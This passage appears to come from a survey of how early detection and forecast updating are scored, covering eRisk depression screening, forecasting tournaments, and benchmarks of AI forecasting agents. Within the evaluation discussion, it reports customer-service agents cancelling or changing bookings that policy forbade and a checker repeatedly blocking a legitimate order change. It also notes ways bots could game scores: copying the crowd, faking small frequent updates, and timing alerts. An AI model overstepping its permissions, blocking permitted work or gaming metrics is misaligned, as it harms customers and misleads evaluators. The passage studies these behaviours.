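The best-known score is the early risk detection error, or ERDE, where lower is better. Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018), in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications*, give its formula and the 2017 settings. A missed case costs 1, a correct silence costs 0, and a false alarm costs the share of depressed users in the test set, which was 0.13. A correct alert after k messages costs

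1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

where o sets when the penalty rises. In the strict version, ERDE₅, o is 5. A correct alert then costs 0.02 after one message, 0.50 after five and 0.99 after ten, almost as much as missing the case.

These costs determine how sure a system should be before it raises an alert. If p is the probability that the user is depressed, alerting now is better than staying silent for good when

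p × (1 − cost of a correct alert) > (1 − p) × 0.13

The threshold is 12% after one message, 21% after five and 95% after ten. A system that becomes 90% sure a user is depressed after reading the tenth message therefore gets a better expected score by not flagging them. Because 13% of the users were depressed, flagging everyone after one message would score better than flagging nobody.

Results from 2025 show how far ERDE₅ can diverge from accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that were right) with recall (the share of depressed users the system flagged).

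| Team and run | Median messages before a correct alert | Precision | Recall | F1 | ERDE₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-SCIR, run 4 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Lotu-Ixa, run 3 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| SINAI-UJA, run 0 | 3 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Capy-team, run 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| NYCUNLP, run 4 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The competition's most accurate run, from HIT-SCIR, has a worse ERDE₅ than a SINAI-UJA run in which three out of four alerts were false. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025), the SINAI-UJA team's paper, describes this as a trade-off between early detection and accuracy. Capy-team flagged nearly everyone almost immediately and still did better than NYCUNLP, which was slower and more precise.

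Parapar and colleagues list several faults in the measure, including that its penalty rises too quickly and that even a perfect system cannot score zero. Trotzek and colleagues found another in the 2017 task, which released each user's messages in ten batches. For users who wrote a lot, the penalty had reached its maximum by the end of the first batch. A system that caught only 18 of the 52 depressed users, with no false alarms, would have scored 10.61%, almost the same as the 10.60% for a system that classified every user correctly after the first batch.

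Their remedy was to measure delay as a percentage of each user's messages. The organisers object that nobody screening live users knows how many messages will follow. They now also report F1 multiplied by a speed factor, whose penalty reaches one half after about 142 messages instead of five. On this score, the HIT-SCIR run gets 0.82 and the SINAI-UJA run 0.38. However, the speed factor depends on the median delay, so a system could delay just under half of its correct alerts without lowering its score.

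All these measures count delay from the first message, as if the evidence had been there from the start. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) questions this for a similar task in which even the negative cases were already at some risk. In that task, a system has to recognise when a user crosses a threshold, and waiting can be reasonable while the signals are weak. To penalise only unjustified delay, a designer would need someone to label when the signs became clear, and then measure delay from that point.

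eRisk also collects a risk score for every user after each release of messages. Systems can lower this score as well as raise it, so it can record a change of belief that the final alert cannot.

### Three meanings of "premature commitment"

Agents can also settle on an answer too soon without a discount or deadline. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) all call this premature commitment, but they define it differently, so their results aren't comparable.

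| Study | Definition of premature commitment | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Datta | Settling early in a way that prevents useful revision | Similarity of a model's internal states across repeated runs |
| Abaskohi and colleagues | Accepting a claim that later evidence in the same run overturns | Share of accepted claims that later evidence overturned |
| Im | Changing a database when the task called for no change | Share of episodes with such a change |

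None of the three varied a reward for answering early, so they cannot show that an incentive caused the behaviour.

Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents. At the fourth step, they compared the model's hidden states (the internal numbers from which it produces its next words) across the ten runs. On questions where the states were more alike, the runs varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. Two other models showed the same pattern.

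This measures whether separate runs have converged. The researchers note that it doesn't show whether any single run updated its beliefs or refused to. Much of the convergence occurred because the runs had read the same documents. Once the researchers controlled for the full text of what the runs had retrieved, the association disappeared. It was also absent on the harder questions, and questions the model consistently got wrong showed about as much convergence as those it got right. Telling the model to commit to a strategy made its runs more uniform than adding neutral text of the same length did, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A designer could use the measure to decide where more sampling is worthwhile, but not to identify an agent that settled too soon.

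DeepRewind, a system built by Abaskohi and colleagues, adds a control layer to an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It keeps a graph of how the agent's sources, claims, plans and draft passages depend on each other. Before the agent accepts a claim, a language model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much accepting it would narrow the competing hypotheses, how much contrary evidence it would hide and how hard it would be to undo. The system multiplies the average of these three estimates by the chance that later research will fail to expose a contradiction, and blocks the claim if the result exceeds 0.35.

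For example, estimates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 average 0.5. If later searches have a 50% chance of exposing a contradiction, the risk is 0.25 and the system allows the claim. If the chance is only 10%, the risk is 0.45 and the system blocks it. If strong evidence against an allowed claim arrives later, the system retracts the claim and marks the plans and passages that depend on it as out of date, but keeps findings that have independent support.

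With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of accepted claims that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from blocking claims. Blocking alone brought the share down to 14.5%, while rollback alone left it at 31.2%. Rollback had little effect partly because a claim is still defined as premature after the system has repaired the damage. Rollback did improve the reports. On one benchmark, the share of expected findings that reached the report rose from 16.2% to 17.8% with rollback alone, 19.0% with blocking alone and 19.6% with both.

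The rate of overturned claims has two weaknesses as a test of judgement. An agent that accepts claims when they are 80% likely to be true will sometimes have one overturned, even if the evidence it had justified accepting the claim. And an agent that stops searching after accepting its first claim will have a perfect record, because it never finds the evidence that would overturn it. Anyone who rewards a low rate should therefore also check how much evidence the agent gathered after accepting a claim.

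Im studied customer-service agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change airline bookings or shop orders. In a typical failure, a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, and the agent cancels anyway. Without added safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 episodes, 58 of them in the airline setting. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, models from April 2025, so the rate may not apply to current agents.

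A simple rule found these cases by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. Language models acting as judges did much worse. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in the 120 episodes they labelled. A GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all 11, and the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. When Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the policy document, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. A developer who trained or selected agents on the GPT-4.1 mini judge's verdicts would give them no reason to avoid forbidden changes.

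Adding checks before each change did not significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes. In one episode, the checking model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because its shortened transcript omitted the order's status. Such checks can block justified actions without improving the agent's judgement.

Im's definition also leaves out some actions that are too early. If the task calls for a change and the agent makes it before doing the necessary checks, the rule counts the action as correct. The rule missed 29 of the episodes in which the annotators found a wrong decision about a change. In 25 of those, the agent had made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

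## What forecasting tournaments show about early forecasts and updating

Organisers of forecasting tournaments want accurate forecasts, but they also want them early, when they are most useful. Because entrants can revise their forecasts, a tournament can reward early forecasts and later corrections separately. The two largest public platforms, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, have tried several ways of doing this.

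### How Metaculus has rewarded early forecasts

In 2016 Metaculus began averaging each forecaster's score over the life of a question. Metaculus' *New scoring system* explained that this rewarded people for being right for as long as possible, and for forecasting early instead of "sneaking in with a prediction at the end". It also acknowledged a drawback, that a last-minute forecast now had very little effect. On a 100-day question, a forecast entered on the final day counts for about 1% of the score. Metaculus was already considering giving the final forecast extra weight, and it later introduced the bonus described above, then dropped it.

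Tournaments with prize money added a separate reward for taking part. Metaculus (2022) describes a rule that divided the prize pool in proportion to each entrant's "take":

take = coverage × e^(score)

The score compares the entrant's forecasts with the crowd's median forecast, using logarithms, and adds up the results over all questions. Copying the median scores zero, so the take equals the coverage. Even with that score, a bot that copied the median on every question in the Trade Signal Tournament would have finished first and won about 15% of the prize pool without contributing any information.

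In November 2021 Metaculus responded by hiding the crowd's forecast for the first part of each question. Up to April 2022, every tournament with a hidden period counted only that period towards coverage. In the platform's example, with three questions and a $1,000 pool, the copying bot wins $68 if every day counts towards coverage and nothing if only the hidden days count. A bot could instead enter 50% while the crowd's forecast was hidden and copy the crowd afterwards. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that hiding the crowd's forecast for 20% to 30% of each question would put such a bot in the bottom half.

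The extra weight on the hidden period gave people a reason to start early without reducing the reward for later revisions, because it applied only to coverage. The accuracy part of the take still counted every day equally. In the 100-day example, moving from 70% to 40% on day 60 raises the expected score by 0.079, which increases the take by about 8%. Missing the hidden period on one question out of 30 reduces the take by about 3%.

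Since March 2024, Metaculus has used peer scores, which compare a forecaster's logarithmic score with the average of everyone else's. Each entrant's prize is proportional to the square of their total score. Metaculus says squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question. Someone who joins every question halfway through, and so earns half as many points, gets only about a quarter as much prize money.

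Squaring also makes a revision worth more to entrants with higher scores. The day-60 revision adds 7.9 peer points on average. A gain of that size raises the squared total by about 1,600 for an entrant with 100 points and by about 15,900 for an entrant with 1,000, so the same revision brings the second entrant nearly ten times as much money. An entrant far below zero gets no prize either way. If revising takes time or computing power, the leaders have much more reason to do it than other entrants do.

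Prizes for only the top few places can distort forecasts more seriously. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one entrant knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others. That entrant finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported honestly and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of its forecasts. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker once the tournament had about ten questions.

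Metaculus chose time-averaged scores because they encourage updating, which keeps the published forecasts current. But it acknowledges that a forecaster who has no time to update may get a poor score despite having good judgement. It has considered separate leaderboards for people who want to forecast once, based on either their last forecast before the crowd's forecast is revealed or their forecast when 10% of the question's duration has passed. Either leaderboard would measure early judgement better but give no credit for responding to the delay report on day 60.

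### Good Judgment Open's participation-weighted score

Good Judgment Open compares a forecaster's Brier score with the median score on each day, averages the differences, and multiplies the result by the share of days the forecaster had an active forecast. Negative scores are better. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives an example with a two-day question that resolves "yes".

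| Forecast | Standing on both days | Standing on the second day only |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 25% | +0.50 | +0.25 |

An early forecast gains more than a late one if it is good and loses more if it is bad. Schuler and colleagues object to the larger loss because early errors, made when less is known, are easier to excuse. They proposed weights that rise over time and the worst possible Brier score, 2, for each day without a forecast. That penalty would push people to enter a forecast immediately, since even a forecast of 50% would reduce the day's error from 2 to 0.5. Their later time-weighted score assigns only 0.5 to missing days.

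The platform's rule does disadvantage forecasters who let their forecasts go out of date. Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasters cannot withdraw from a question, so anyone who stops updating will fall behind as the crowd learns more.

But the rule also rewards exaggeration on questions that can end early, as shown above. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's forecast started too high and then fell, which is what the faulty incentive would produce, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone was exploiting it deliberately. This is weak evidence, since it is only one question and people may have overestimated the chance of a resignation. They also cite a forecaster who did consider the timing of the reward. This person, who was in the top 1% on a sister platform that used the same software, commented that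 a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" would probably take five years to arrive, by which time they wouldn't care.

### Why copied forecasts can slow the crowd

Sempere and Lawsen argue that rewarding people for forecasting on many questions makes the crowd "sticky", or slow to respond to news. People can collect points by copying the crowd's forecast, and those who do this tend not to come back and update. Their old forecasts then keep the average close to where it was.

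Suppose 100 people forecast 70% on the product launch, and 80 of them copied the crowd. After the delay report, only the other 20 update, moving to 40%. The average falls only to 64%, and the median stays at 70%.

Having the copiers refresh their forecasts automatically works if the crowd forecast is an average, because each round of copying brings it closer to 40%. If it is a simple median, the 80 copiers copy 70% again and the crowd forecast stays at 70%. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. This helps when the copiers are inactive, but not when they are bots that copy the crowd every hour, because their forecasts are always recent.

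Whether forecasters gain by copying the crowd depends on what their scores are compared with. Sempere and Lawsen prove that if a score compares each person with the average of everyone's Brier scores, copying the crowd's average forecast is never worse than leaving a question blank, and is better whenever forecasters disagree. Metaculus' current peer scores work similarly, and Metaculus confirms that the crowd forecast gets a positive score. Good Judgment Open compares people with the median score, so someone who copies the median forecast scores about zero, the same as someone who doesn't forecast.

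The evidence that copying was worthwhile is fairly good. Besides the Trade Signal calculation, Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of Metaculus' top ten forecasters had been less accurate per question than the crowd. They did not measure whether copying made the crowd slower to respond to news. A direct test would compare how quickly the crowd responds to similar news when its forecast is visible and when it is hidden.

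### How accurate human forecasters update

The best evidence on human updating comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran forecasting contests on geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2015 as part of a US intelligence programme. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of the project's forecasters on 481 questions, half of which lasted 81 days or longer. The forecasters worked without seeing each other's forecasts, and each had updated on at least ten questions.

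Even these forecasters left their first forecast unchanged on most questions. On average, they attempted 113 questions and updated on 43. They averaged two forecasts per question, including the first, and a typical update was 20 percentage points.

The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, then measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other. They sorted people by whether they updated more or less often than the median forecaster, and whether they did so in larger or smaller steps. The Brier scores below add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so always forecasting 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

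| Updating habit | Forecasters | Brier score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 |

Updating often and updating in small steps seem to reflect different strengths. People who updated often made first forecasts that were no more accurate than other people's, but their last forecasts were better. They also logged in more and read more of the news the platform linked to. People who updated in small steps made more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct.

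Telling forecasters or AI agents to make smaller updates would therefore be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by recalculating each person's last forecast as if all their updates had been larger or smaller. Shrinking every update by 30% made Brier scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones, which suggests that forecasters under-reacted slightly.

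Another of their tests seems to show the opposite. It compares how much a forecast moves over time with how much a Bayesian's forecast should move, given where it started. By this measure, forecasts moved too much on average, and only people who made small updates moved their forecasts by about the right amount. Both results can be true because rescaling every update tests whether the *net* change from first forecast to last was large enough, while the second test counts all the movement. A forecaster who goes from 70% to 50%, back to 65% and then to 55% has moved 45 points in total but only 15 overall. If the evidence supported a steady decline to 40%, this forecaster moved around too much and still ended up too high. An evaluator who uses only one of these measures could therefore misjudge how an agent updates.

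Updating habits were also very stable. When each person's questions were split in half, the correlation between the halves was 0.98 for how often they updated and 0.79 for the size of their updates, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using these habits to identify good forecasters before any questions resolve. That could work for people who have no reason to fake the habits, but if developers rewarded an AI agent for frequent small updates, the agent could make them without reading any news.

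More updating may not always help. The project's "superforecasters", the top 2% each year, averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per update. Among them, the link between frequent updating and accuracy was much weaker. The researchers suggest that the benefit of each extra revision may shrink or reverse as revisions add up, which matters for bots that could revise every hour. They also warn that their results may not apply where news comes in a few large steps, as in clinical trials.

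In one part of the project, the organisers randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to an hour of training on base rates, combining sources and updating. The trained forecasters made updates that were 12% smaller on average, and their forecasts were more accurate. They also updated 15% more often, although that difference could be due to chance. Training can therefore change how people update, but the experiment did not vary the reward for updating.

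### Scoring the same forecasts with different weights

In the study that introduced the time-weighted Brier score, Schuler and colleagues also used Good Judgment Project data, with 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. Larger updates were again associated with worse accuracy under every version of the score, with regression coefficients between 0.24 and 0.28. They give a similar explanation, that people whose first forecasts were wrong had more to correct.

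Superforecasters stood out slightly more when the score gave later days more weight. The gap between superforecaster teams and other forecasters was 0.85 under the score with linearly rising weights, about 0.78 under the ignorance-prior score, which weights all days equally, and 0.56 under the plain Brier score. Schuler and colleagues take this as evidence that the linear score is the best measure of foresight. The argument is partly circular, because the superforecasters had earned their status with good scores in earlier seasons and, as Atanasov and colleagues found, updated more than twice as often as other people. A score that emphasises late accuracy tends to favour frequent updaters, whether or not they have more foresight. The superforecasters also worked in teams, so the gap doesn't measure only individual skill.

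For most purposes, the choice between equal and rising weights made almost no difference. The correlation between the ignorance-prior and linear scores was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If someone forecasts on the first day and never changes the forecast, the error is the same every day, so any set of weights gives the same average. Time weights can separate forecasters only if they revise their forecasts or start at different times, and most people in these tournaments revised little. The two scores could diverge much more for AI agents that update every day.

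How the scores handled missing days mattered more. The plain Brier score, which ignores the days before a person's first forecast, correlated with the other scores at only 0.63 to 0.69. Training and teamwork were associated with better results under the plain score but not under the others. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings may have delayed people's first forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues used a score that fills in missing days and did find a benefit from training, but they studied a smaller group of more active forecasters.

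None of this shows how people would have behaved if the tournament had used different weights, including whether they would have started earlier or revised more often. Changing the weights afterwards can change someone's rank, but everyone made their forecasts under the same basic rule, the mean daily Brier score described earlier, which weights all days equally. Organisers explained this rule at the start of each season. Anyone who forecast on at least 25 questions received a gift certificate worth $150 or, in later seasons, $250, regardless of their accuracy or how often they updated. Accurate forecasters gained a place on the leaderboard and perhaps superforecaster status.

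To find that out, a platform would have to assign forecasters to different scoring rules at random. Comparing how forecasters updated before and after one of Metaculus' rule changes would give weaker evidence. In November 2021, for example, Metaculus introduced both a reward for early participation and a period when it hid the crowd's forecast, so either could have caused a change in updating.

### What rankings of AI forecasters measure

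Metaculus runs several contests that AI systems can enter, and they differ greatly in how they reward revision. The main ones are part of FutureEval, its programme for measuring how well AI predicts real events. FutureEval holds a $50,000 tournament with 300 to 500 questions three times a year, and a smaller one called MiniBench, with about 60 questions, starts every two weeks. The spring 2026 tournament ranked bots by a spot score, and Metaculus does not require bots to update in these contests. A high rank under a spot score is evidence of good judgement at one moment, but it doesn't show how the bot would respond to later news, and a low rank doesn't show that a bot resists updating.

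Metaculus also uses spot scores to compare AI with experts, so that comparison has the same limit. In the four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters outperformed the ten best bots, but much stronger models have appeared since.

The Market Pulse tournament, which offers $7,500 in prizes, requires bots to keep updating their forecasts, so it is a better place to look for failures to revise. Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the platform's most popular tournament for people, but they can't win prizes there.

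A bot could beat a person in a contest like the Cup without better judgement, because Metaculus' standard peer scores are averaged over time. Suppose both would move from 70% to 40% after reading the delay report, but the bot reads it on day 60 and the person on day 74. The bot gains about 2.7 points on that question from speed alone. As of late 2023, the median peer score on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions was only 2 points. A bot can also enter a forecast soon after a question opens and check the news every night, which few people will do for hundreds of questions. This is useful to anyone who needs current forecasts, but it means the ranking reflects availability as well as skill.

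Changing the scoring rule can even reverse the rankings. For example, two bots might answer many questions like the one about the product launch. The first starts at the correct 70% and never revises. The second starts at 55%, but on day 60 it moves to the correct probability, which is 40% if there is a delay report and 86% if there isn't. The first bot leads by 4.7 points per question on average under a spot score taken on the first day, but the second leads by 1.9 points under a time-averaged score.

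A time-averaged ranking still doesn't isolate the ability to revise. A bot with excellent first forecasts may rank highly even if it ignores every later development, provided its early lead is large enough. An evaluator with the full record can separate the accuracy of first forecasts from the skill of revising them by calculating the score each bot would have received if it had never changed its first forecast. The difference between that score and its actual score is the value of its revisions.

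## Measuring how far AI forecasters move when news arrives

An AI forecaster that still reports 70% after the day-60 delay report may never have searched for news, may have searched and missed the report, or may have read it and changed its forecast too little. Researchers measure revision in two ways. In a before-and-after test, they ask a model for a probability, show it one news item and ask again. They know what the model has read, so a forecast that barely moves points to a fault in how the model used the news. In a replay, an agent works through past events in date order and has to find the news itself in an archive that grows day by day. A replay is closer to real use, but an outdated forecast could come from any of the three failures.

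A before-and-after test needs a control, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a small model twice on 500 questions, changing only the random seed. The two sets of forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average, even though each forecast was the median of five samples. A 6-point move after a news item is therefore weak evidence that the model responded to the news.

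### One news item at a time

Yuan and colleagues built a before-and-after test called EvolveCast from yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that had at least 100 forecasts each. They treated a new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for news from the week before it, and kept the article that most resembled the comment. This gave 1,613 question-article pairs. The model forecasts once as if on the day the question opened, and again as if on the day the article came out, with the headline in the prompt. The test compares the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

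The study tested three small reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series and three ordinary models of the same sizes. The table shows how often each model's stated confidence moved in the same direction as the crowd's forecast (up, down or no change).

| Model family and size | Reasoning version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 24% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 35% | 26% |
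| Llama, 8 billion | 34% | 22% |

A model choosing at random would match the crowd a third of the time, so only two of the six did better than chance, and only slightly. When the researchers asked only for the direction, not for probabilities, the best model reached 49%. They conclude that models often get the direction right but move too little, which somewhat overstates the models' accuracy on direction.

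Some of the mismatches come from the answer format. Models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not report a change smaller than about ten percentage points. If the crowd goes from 70% to 67% and the model stays at 7, that counts as a mismatch. Asking for percentages would let evaluators detect smaller revisions.

The evidence that models move too little is less direct than the summary suggests. The typical gap between a model's move and the crowd's was about 15 to 16 points, but this measure doesn't distinguish moves that are too small from moves that are too large. The models were also further from the crowd after the news than before it, which could happen if the crowd moved and the models didn't, or if the models moved the wrong way. The best support for under-reaction comes from the direction-only version, where the 7- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning models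 strongly favored "no change".

The crowd also had more information, since its forecast reflected all the news since the question opened, while the model saw one headline. Suppose a strike, a recall and a supplier's delay together took the crowd from 70% to 40%, and the delay accounted for only 10 of those points. A model that read only about the delay and moved 10 points would have responded correctly, but it would appear to have moved 20 points too little. Yuan and colleagues also ran a version that included all the news items they had collected since the question opened. The match rate fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter one, so a lack of news was probably not the main problem. Telling the models the crowd's current forecast did not help either. These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, and much larger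 ones may behave differently.

### When the crowd is slow

A crowd is a good reference only if it moves by the right amount and on time. As the previous section showed, copied forecasts can hold a crowd's median at 70% after the better-informed members have moved to 40%. If the median has fallen only to 55%, a model that moves straight to 40% appears to overshoot by 15 points, while one that under-reacts by stopping at 55% gets a perfect score.

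Yuan and colleagues defend their reference by pointing to Metaculus' calibration record, in which roughly half of the observed frequencies fall inside the 90% interval around perfect calibration. About nine in ten should fall inside it if the crowd is perfectly calibrated, so the record supports their reference less than they suggest. Calibration is also a poor measure of how quickly a crowd updates. In the opening example, 70 of the 100 product launches are on time, so a crowd that left every forecast at 70% would be perfectly calibrated despite ignoring all 35 delay reports.

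Comparing forecasts with outcomes works better if the evaluator sorts questions by the news that arrived. The product ships in only 14 of the 35 cases with a delay report, or 40%, so a crowd forecast of 55% on those questions is 15 points too high. The evaluator can also check how the crowd's forecast moves later. If the crowd has fully absorbed a piece of news, the direction of its next move should be unpredictable, so a crowd whose falls are usually followed by further falls is reacting too slowly.

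The day the evaluator reads the crowd's forecast also matters. In EvolveCast, an article can come out up to a week before the comment that led the researchers to it, and many forecasters may not have seen the article on the day it came out.

A strong model may also move before the market does. Goel and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 sometimes moved ahead of the prediction market Polymarket, for example on the winner of the 2026 Super Bowl. A test that used the market as its reference would have counted that early move as an error. On other questions GPT 5.5 lagged behind the market or did much worse, so these examples don't show that it forecast better than the market overall.

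### Three months of replayed news

FutureSim, the replay benchmark from Goel and colleagues, gives an agent 330 questions, such as who will become Nepal's next prime minister. For each question, the agent can name up to five answers and assign them probabilities. It starts with about 7.1 million news articles, and another 244,000 arrive over 88 simulated days. Each day, the agent can search the archive and submit or revise any forecast before moving on, but nobody tells it which questions to revisit.

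The score for a forecast standing on a given day is

daily score = 1 − Σ (p(o) − y(o))²

where p(o) is the probability given to answer o, and y(o) is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. The sum includes the right answer even if the agent did not name it. Certainty in the right answer scores 1, no forecast scores 0 and certainty in a wrong answer scores −1. The time-weighted score averages the daily scores over the days a question is open, adds up the averages for all questions and multiplies the total by 100. Every day of a question has the same weight.

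As with the Brier score, the penalty for keeping an outdated forecast is the squared gap between the old and updated probabilities on each remaining day, here summed over the answers. Suppose an agent gives candidate A 50% and candidate B 20%, and a new poll supports 20% and 60% instead. The squared gaps are 0.09 and 0.16, or 0.25 in total. If half of the question's days remain, revising gains 12.5 points on average. On a question open for 70 days, each week of delay loses 2.5 points.

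GPT 5.5 had the best accuracy, with its most likely answer correct on 25% of questions by the end. The questions are hard, partly because the researchers removed those that models could already answer confidently from older news. The other four models all started with a negative average score. A well-calibrated forecaster has an expected score of at least zero under this rule, however little information it has, so a negative average is a sign of overconfidence.

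Whether agents kept their first forecasts depended on the model. GPT 5.5 made the best forecasts on the first day and improved throughout. DeepSeek V4 Pro revised almost every question and improved substantially from a weak start, while GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates. Qwen3.6 Plus, which forecast on only 37% of the questions, showed entrenchment. Its score worsened over the three months because, as Goel and colleagues describe it, the agent overconfidently reinforced its existing predictions.

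Instructions also affected how often the agents updated. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the rest of the simulation, so the researchers added prompts that encouraged them to update. DeepSeek's frequent revisions are therefore partly a response to those prompts. An evaluator who saw only the early runs might have concluded that the model could not revise its forecasts.

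The researchers also changed the conditions for GPT 5.5 to see what its accuracy depended on.

| Condition | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No new articles after the first day | 17.9% |
| New articles every day | 24.8% |
| Each question asked separately, one day before it resolves | 31.2% |

Daily news raised accuracy by about 7 points, so the agent did use it. But the same model was even more accurate when it forecast each question from scratch just before the end. Goel and colleagues take the gap as evidence of inefficient updating. An agent starting from scratch has no earlier forecast to hold on to, but it also gives each question its full attention, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The fresh forecasts named the right answer more often, but their Brier skill score was no better. Their accuracy also depended on searching skill, falling by half when the researchers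 allowed only one search, using the question's title.

Another experiment gave every model Qwen's poor initial forecasts as a starting point. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all improved them by similar amounts. But no model raised the average score to zero, which it could have done by withdrawing every forecast, even though the agents could see negative scores as questions resolved. The result looks like anchoring, but the prompt also told agents to skip questions without specific new evidence rather than forecast them again from scratch. This discouraged agents from lowering all their forecasts, which they would have had good reason to do if they noticed the forecasts were generally too confident. Testing whether a model keeps an answer because the answer is its own requires a different design, which the next section covers.

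All three models in the memory test performed worse without their notes. When a search returned weak evidence, agents with notes often kept a sensible forecast instead of moving to a plausible but unsupported one. The researchers also saw agents treat their own old reasoning as established fact, which led to overconfident mistakes.

### Fixed dates and a research notebook

Because FutureSim agents choose when to revise, a model can do badly simply because it never revisits its forecasts. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove that choice in *Forecast-Dojo* by requiring a forecast on set dates. Their replay environment contains 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million news articles. They tested 12 models on 230 events from March to May 2026, with at least three forecast dates per event.

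In the basic version, the agent starts afresh on every date and can search only articles published by then. The scores below are Brier scores summed over all possible answers, so the worst possible score is 2.

| Forecaster | First third of the event | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Models without search tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
| Models with search tools | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Models with search tools and a notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 |
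| Polymarket prices | 0.597 | 0.438 |

The models improved only if they could search, and they improved more when more new evidence had appeared. Between one date and the next, the average score improved by 0.007 when there was little new evidence and by 0.071 when there was the most. Ye and colleagues estimated the amount of new evidence from what the other models had written in their notebooks, so their estimate leaves out evidence that every model missed. Models that recorded more new evidence also tended to improve more over an event, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the number of searches and improvement was only 0.31. With 12 models, neither figure is precise, but they suggest that evaluators should not use the number of searches to measure how well an agent keeps up with news.

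The market improved about two and a half times as much as the models with search tools. The researchers acknowledge that some of this lead may come from information outside the news archive. The way they chose events also favours the market. If an event's price moved less than 50 points in total, counting every rise and fall, they kept the event only if the price ended closer to the eventual outcome than it began. This excludes quiet events on which the market became less accurate, so the market's rate of improvement is not a fair target for an agent.

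The notebook carries the agent's assessment, evidence and open questions from one date to the next. It reduced the cost of a forecast by 8% to 33% for the five proprietary models, with a median of 24%. For GPT-5.5, the average cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90. The savings were largest when little had happened since the last forecast. Forecast quality improved for six of the 12 models and worsened for the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent improvement came mainly from producing fewer unusable answers. When it gave a usable forecast both with and without the notebook, the notebook made almost no difference.

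Late forecasts from agents with notebooks and from agents starting afresh differed in score by only 0.006 on average. If the agents with notebooks had clung strongly to their recorded views, their late forecasts should have been clearly worse, so the notebooks probably did not do much harm on average. A developer who adds a notebook to save money should still check its effect on each model.

### Written beliefs and explicit Bayesian updating

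An agent can also keep a running record of its belief during a single research session. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a system from April 2026 that does this. At every step, it rewrites a short summary containing a probability, a confidence level, the evidence on each side and the open questions. The forecast date stays fixed while the agent gathers more information, so the experiment does not test whether an agent returns to a question weeks later.

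Murphy compared agents with and without the summary on 400 forecasting tasks. He scored them with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The summary added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points lower with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains came mainly from prediction-market questions, where the prompt included the current market price. Repeated runs of the Gemini models also agreed much more closely with the summary than without it, so the summary may have helped by keeping forecasts near that price.

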